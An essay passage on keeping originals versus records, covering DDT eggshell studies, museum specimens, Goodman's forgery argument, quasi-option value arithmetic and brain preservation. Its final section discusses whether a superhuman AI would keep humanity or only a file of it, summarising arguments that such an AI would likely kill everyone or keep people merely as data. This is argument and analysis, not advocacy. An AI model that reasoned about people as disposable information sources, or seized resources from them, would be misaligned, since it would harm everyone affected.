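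*Chlorinated hydrocarbons and eggshell changes in raptorial and fish-eating birds* (Hickey and Anderson, 1968) found that the eggshells of three declining birds of prey in the United States had also become thinner from 1947, by 19 per cent or more. The Field Museum's *Eggshells, DDT, Collections, and Study Design* describes how Hickey and Anderson looked for places and species where the thinning should be absent if the insecticide DDT was responsible. Peregrine eggs from islands off British Columbia, where they did not expect DDT to have done harm, showed no significant change. The eggs of Californian hawks, eagles and owls that hunt land mammals showed no significant change either. These birds take in less DDT than birds that feed on aquatic prey.

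The dates fitted too, since DDT came into general use in Britain between 1946 and 1948. But something else might have changed in the same years, so researchers at the Patuxent Wildlife Research Center ran an experiment. They added a little DDT to the food of some ducks and kestrels and not others, and the birds that ate it laid eggs with thinner shells (Patuxent Research Notes, *DDE and birds of prey*). The old eggs provided further evidence. *Egg and skin collections as a resource for long-term ecological studies* (Green and Scharlemann, 2003) describes how David Peakall used ether to wash chemical residues out of the membranes inside museum shells without destroying them. Eggs from before 1947 contained no DDT, and later ones had high levels. The US government banned DDT in 1972, and the peregrine recovered.

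Suppose a museum in 1940 had copied out its egg labels, photographed the eggs and then thrown the eggs away. Green and Scharlemann say that a specimen's data usually include the species, date and approximate place, and sometimes the clutch size, so the labels would have shown where and when peregrines used to breed. The photographs would have shown the eggs' colour and outline and, with a ruler in the picture, their length and breadth. But an egg 52 millimetres long and 41 wide has a shell weighing about 3.88 grams at the old index and 3.26 grams at the new one, and a photograph would not show the difference.

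A more careful museum might have recorded the weights of the eggshells. Green and Scharlemann say that shell weight is commonly recorded for eggs in collections, and someone could have discovered the thinning from a good enough catalogue alone. The catalogue would not have shown that the eggs lacked DDT residues, because a museum in 1940 had no reason to test for them.

The shells were themselves incomplete, because the collectors had thrown away the contents, and researchers cannot study the proteins that were lost. The thinnest eggs may also have broken before they reached a collection, which would hide some of the thinning. Still, researchers can use shells to answer more than one unexpected question. In 1998 Rhys Green found that the eggshells of four species of thrush had been getting thinner for 150 years, starting long before DDT. One possible cause is acid pollution, which may have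 reduced the calcium available to the birds.

The peregrine case shows that an original can turn out to matter in a way its keepers had not imagined, but it can't tell us how often this happens. People who run museums like to tell that story, and nobody talks about the specimens that never helped answer a question. Marini and colleagues themselves complain that scientists seldom use egg collections.

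### Digital specimens

Museums now scan and photograph huge numbers of specimens, and many of their staff have said that this does not make the originals redundant. The IUCN Species Survival Commission's *Position Statement on the vital role of biological collections* (2026) calls specimens and the information kept with them the physical source of the original data, and says they remain irreplaceable even as collections become available online. DiSSCo Prepare, a European project on digitizing collections, states that digital specimens can never replace physical ones.

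*Specimen collection is essential for modern science* (Nachman, Beckman and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest argument for continuing to collect whole animals. It replies to the biologist A. Q. Byrne, who had proposed that museums stop killing animals and rely on tissue samples, recordings, photographs and scans instead. Nachman and colleagues use all these methods and want more of them, and they describe a project that is making three-dimensional X-ray scans of about 20,000 vertebrates. But they think photographs, recordings and DNA sequences, even together, don't give the same quality of information as a whole animal. With only a DNA sample, for example, nobody can learn how most of the animal's genes relate to its anatomy.

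Their other examples resemble the eggs. When a new hantavirus appeared in the south-western United States in 1993, researchers identified deer mice as the main carrier and traced the virus using tissues that two museums had stored. A photograph of a mouse would not have shown which virus it carried. *Hidden treasures of herbaria* (2025) reports four undescribed species of powdery mildew, a group of fungi, from a single university collection, and warns that some species look so alike that no image can separate them. Sequencing the specimens can separate them, and it also corrected old identifications.

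DiSSCo's "never" is too strong if it applies to every purpose. A botanist who wants to know where a plant grew in 1900 may need only the label. A file can also outlast its specimen. *Type Genomics* (2025) says that images are insufficient for many groups of organisms, but also that light, oxygen and water slowly damage specimens even in ideal storage, and that insects, fire and war have destroyed some completely. In 2018 a fire at the National Museum of Brazil burned most of a collection of about 20 million items. For many of them, any surviving photographs and scans are all that is left.

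Museums have good reasons to make digital copies, but having a copy is a poor reason to discard the original. The people who argue this have an interest in the conclusion, because they look after the collections and want funding for them, but the evidence from the mice and mildews doesn't depend on their motives.

### Goodman and the perfect forgery

The philosopher Nelson Goodman defended a more general version of the same idea in *Languages of Art* (1968). He imagined Rembrandt's *Lucretia* beside a copy so good that he could not tell them apart by looking. Many people would say that there is then no aesthetic difference between the two, only a difference in price. Goodman disagreed:

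1. A viewer who sees no difference today may learn to see one later.
2. Knowing that one picture is a Rembrandt and the other a copy is some evidence that there is a difference to find.
3. That knowledge also gives the viewer a reason to look at the two pictures differently now, since looking is how people train their eyes.
4. The fact that one is a copy therefore already matters aesthetically, before anyone has seen the difference.

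Goodman used the example of Han van Meegeren, who painted fake Vermeers in the 1930s that leading experts accepted. Today an ordinary gallery visitor can pick them out. Part of the reason is that critics had been counting the fakes as Vermeers, so the fakes helped form their idea of what a Vermeer looked like. Once critics took the fakes out of the group, the differences became obvious.

Something like this could happen to Ruth's family. If they lived with a slightly wrong copy for ten years, their memory of how she joked and argued would come partly from the copy, so the copy would seem more and more accurate to them. If the original were gone, they would have nothing to correct the copy against.

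Elliot objected to replicas because they have the wrong history, however well they match the original. Goodman's argument is instead about a difference that somebody might one day see.

He did not apply it to every art. A printed score of a Haydn symphony is as genuine as the composer's manuscript if the notes are the same, because musical notation settles which features belong to the work, and the colour of the ink is not one of them. Painting has no such notation, so we can't safely ignore any feature of the canvas. A brain is like a painting in this way. If neuroscientists had a notation for people, a technician could check Ruth's scan against it symbol by symbol and safely discard whatever the notation left out.

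The obvious objection to keeping originals because their records may be incomplete is that nobody could ever discard anything. A used bus ticket differs from its photograph in ways that someone might one day learn to detect and care about, but it would be absurd to store every used ticket for that reason.

The objection does not refute Goodman, because he was writing about how to look at pictures, not about what to store. But it does show that his argument is not a sufficient reason for keeping things, since a difference may turn up between any original and its copy. To decide what to keep, people also need some idea of how likely a difference is, how much it would matter, what it costs to keep the original, and whether they will find out in time to use the knowledge.

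### What it is worth to wait

In 1974 two papers by economists, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, combined these considerations in a single calculation for irreversible projects, such as developing a natural area. Their main result was that someone who relies on today's average expectations, and ignores what they may learn later, will be too ready to make an irreversible choice. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value. It exists even for a person who doesn't mind taking risks.

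Suppose, with invented numbers, that an archive that needs space would gain 30 by destroying an original now or 20 by destroying it later. Keeping the original for good counts as 0. There is a 20 per cent chance that the record lacks something worth 100.

| Choice | Record complete (80 per cent) | Record incomplete (20 per cent) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy now | 30 | −70 | 10 |
| Wait, find out, and destroy only if the record is complete | 20 | 0 | 16 |
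| Wait, find out nothing, and destroy anyway | 20 | −80 | 0 |
| Keep for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Destroying the original now is worth 10. Waiting is worth 16 if the archivist expects to find out whether the record is complete, so in that case she should wait. If nobody will ever find out, waiting is worth 0 and she should destroy the original now. The quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to someone who waits, which is 16 − 0 = 16. An archivist who waits also gives up the 10 from destroying the original now, so if she expects to find out, the net advantage of waiting is 16 − 10 = 6.

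The same arithmetic supports destroying the bus ticket now. If p is the chance that the record is incomplete, destroying the ticket now is worth 30 − 100p and waiting to find out is worth 20(1 − p), so waiting is better only if p is above 12.5 per cent. If p is one in a thousand, destroying the ticket now is worth 29.9 and waiting is worth about 20.

Tests of whether a record is complete are rarely perfect. For example, a test might never raise a false alarm but detect a missing feature only half the time. In one case in ten, the test would then miss an incomplete record and the archive would lose 80. Waiting would now be worth 16 − 0.1 × 80, or 8, which is less than 10. To justify the delay in this example, the test would have to detect more than 62.5 per cent of incomplete records.

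If no test can establish whether a copy shares Ruth's experience, nobody will learn anything by waiting, so there is no advantage in postponing the decision. Destroying the original now still makes sense only if that is worth more than keeping it for good. If the possible loss is 1,000 rather than 100, destroying now is worth 30 − 200, or −170, while keeping the original is still worth 0. By this calculation, keeping the original permanently is the better choice when the stakes are high and the doubt can never be resolved.

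The 20 per cent is the least reliable of these numbers. Estimating it would require a list of past records showing which ones turned out to lack something important. No such list exists, and it would be hard to compile accurately, because destroying an original usually destroys the means of finding out what its record lacked. If the museums had thrown away their eggs in 1940, Ratcliffe would still have found broken eggs, but he might never have known that the shells had once been heavier.

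Curators can sometimes improve the estimate by destroying part of a collection. Marini and colleagues mention that eggs without good labels are still useful for research that destroys them. This works because there are many eggs. Since there is only one Ruth, the results of a study that destroyed her would come too late to help decide whether to keep her.

The calculation also adds everyone's gains and losses together. An archive can do this when deciding how to use its own shelf space. But if Ruth is healthy and her housing co-operative would gain 30 by replacing her, the co-operative gets the gain and Ruth bears the loss. Most people would think this unacceptable without her consent, whatever the total.

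### An original that will perish anyway

Suppose instead that Ruth is dying. Nobody can keep her for good, so that row of the table no longer applies. Even a poor record may then be well worth having, because the alternative is no record at all. Her family may be right to want a scan, even though they would be wrong to trade her for one if she were healthy.

She might also consider having her brain preserved. In 2015 Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy published a method that combines two older ones. Technicians pump glutaraldehyde, a chemical that locks proteins in place, through the brain's blood vessels. They then replace much of the water with a kind of antifreeze and cool the brain to about −135 °C, so that it solidifies without forming ice. In rabbit and pig brains preserved this way, the synapses still looked intact under an electron microscope.

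The procedure is fatal, and nobody knows how to reverse it. Its attraction is that it keeps a perishable original from decaying, which gives Ruth back the option of learning first and scanning later. It doesn't guarantee any outcome. The neuroscientists' median estimate of 40 per cent was for the chance of recovering some memories from brain structure, not for her chance of waking up.

A digital scan of a brain contains only what the scanner detected at the time. Scanning requires cutting the brain into slices. Some machines image the surface, then shave off that layer and lose it, while others collect the slices on tape so that someone can look again. A whole preserved brain may still contain molecules that today's scanners miss, just as the membranes in the old eggshells contained residues that nobody had thought of. If researchers in 2080 decide that a certain receptor is essential to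 character, they could look for it in the preserved brain, but the scan would help only if it had recorded that receptor.

A preserved brain is also incomplete, like a blown egg. Its electrical activity has stopped, some small molecules will have washed out, and glutaraldehyde can alter proteins so that they are hard to identify. Every later scan will also lack anything that preservation destroyed.

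A great advantage of a file is that people can keep copies of it in several countries. A preserved brain is a single object that has to stay cold for as long as anyone wants to keep it. In the 1970s a cryonics society in California ran short of money, and several of the bodies in its vault at Chatsworth thawed and decayed. If a stored brain has a 1 per cent chance of being lost each year, its chance of lasting a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it is about 90 per cent.

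For now, the file's size cancels much of its advantage. Images of one mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex take up about 1.4 petabytes. At the same resolution, images of a whole brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take up roughly 1.7 million petabytes. Turchin and Chernyakov estimated that a bare list of the brain's connections would take up about 10 petabytes. An archive would therefore be under great pressure to keep the list and delete the images, discarding almost everything based on a theory about what matters.

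The choice also depends on what Ruth thinks counts as surviving. If she believes that she is a living organism or a particular brain, no scan can save her, but a future repair of her brain conceivably could. If she thinks psychological continuity is enough, either might save her. Preserving the brain leaves both options open, so it makes sense to preserve it first and scan it only when scanning is much better or the storage is in danger.

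Timing is a harder question because brain tissue begins to deteriorate soon after the blood stops flowing. The best preservation would start at or before the moment of death, and starting before death means giving up some life. Suppose Ruth values a successful revival at 100 and thinks its chance is 5 per cent with prompt preservation and 3 per cent after a delay. Starting early is then worth an extra 2 to her, before counting the life she gives up. If her remaining weeks are worth 5 to her, she should live them. If she has only a few painful hours left, worth 1, she might reasonably choose to start early, where the law allows it. These numbers are guesses about a technology that does not exist, and a small change in them can reverse the answer.

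### Would a powerful AI keep people, or a file?

So far, people have decided what to keep. Some writers on artificial intelligence have asked what an AI much more capable than people would do with humanity if it had the power to choose. One hopeful suggestion is that it would find us useful as a source of information.

The online essay *AI Needs Us?* assumes an AI that wants to learn as much as possible, and argues that no model of humanity could be complete, so destroying the original would destroy knowledge. It draws first on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given set of data. A million repetitions of "01" have a very short program, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly don't. The essay suggests that a human life may be more like the coin tosses. It adds that some processes have no shortcut, so the only way to find out what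 they will do is to let them run. Finally, it appeals to chaos. By about the ninth collision on a billiard table, a prediction has to allow for the gravity of a person standing nearby.

These arguments don't quite establish the conclusion. Data that can't be compressed still fit in a file of the same length, so the first idea shows only that a complete record would be large. A computer can also run a process that has no shortcuts, one step at a time. Chaos is a better reason to keep the original, because a simulation would drift away from real history. An AI that wanted to know what humanity will actually do next would have to keep us and watch. But if it wanted to know what creatures like us tend to do, a simulation that drifted might still have the right statistics, as a good climate model does.

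The essay argues against relying on a rough model, because rare, unpredictable events can make it inaccurate. It adds that a simulation detailed enough to be accurate might contain conscious people, whom the AI would kill by switching it off. This would restrain only an AI that cared about killing them.

One reader of the essay objected that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to compute them, so an AI devoted to learning would have just as good a reason to turn people into computers that calculate pi. The author answered that such an AI would prefer complex subjects to simple ones. Another reader said that an AI would need real humans to calibrate its simulations, but could dispense with the humans afterwards. The author doubted that the calibration could succeed. The reader replied that even if simulation was possible, the AI would need the original to verify it.

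The best argument for keeping people is that an AI may need them to verify its record. If it doubted that the record was complete and expected to find out, it would have a reason to leave people alone in the meantime. The archivist waits for the same reason, but plans to destroy the original once the record has passed. The better the AI was at checking, the sooner people would stop being useful to it. Only a permanent doubt about something the AI valued highly would give it a lasting reason to keep the original.

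Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject the suggestion that it would keep us alive because it found us interesting. They doubt that the AI would be curious in the way we are. A chess program wins without feeling determined to, and they think an AI could likewise investigate the world without anything like fascination. If it did value interesting things, it could use the matter and energy that people need to make something it found far more interesting. And if it wanted a memento of its origins, it might preserve our brains or keep a digital file of how our atoms were arranged.

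Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that such a file would be complete. Their argument only requires that the AI value whatever is missing less than the resources it would gain by not keeping people alive. They also allow for exceptions, such as an AI selling the record of Earth to distant aliens who then run digital copies of us, though they don't consider that a happy ending.

| | *AI Needs Us?* | Yudkowsky and Soares |
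|---|---|---|
| The AI's aims | It wants to learn as much as possible, and prefers complex subjects | It probably doesn't value fascination or its own history, and would find better objects for them if it did |
| The file | Always incomplete in ways that matter to the AI | Good enough for whatever the AI might want from it |
| What happens to people | The AI keeps them and observes them | The AI most likely kills them, perhaps keeping a record |

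The disagreement is mostly about aims. If the AI puts no value on information about humans, it loses nothing by destroying the original, even if the file is incomplete. If it values us even slightly, the resources needed to keep us become important. For an AI that could use most of the Sun's energy, these might be a very small share of what it has, since the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. An AI that had not yet left the Earth would have to give up a much larger share. A future AI's aims can't be derived from information theory, and the essay reaches its conclusion by assuming them.

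Even a favourable answer would give people less protection than it seems to. The researchers who value animals most as sources of information keep them in drawers and jars. Nachman and colleagues defended killing more of them, under permits and for good scientific reasons, because researchers can learn things from a dead specimen that they cannot learn from a photograph. An AI with the same attitude might keep a few thousand people, or a few thousand preserved brains, and would have no reason to care whether they were free or happy. One commenter on *AI Needs Us?* argued similarly that survival inside simulations could still involve suffering on a large scale. An AI that kept Ruth for her information would protect her interest in staying alive only while that interest coincided with its own.
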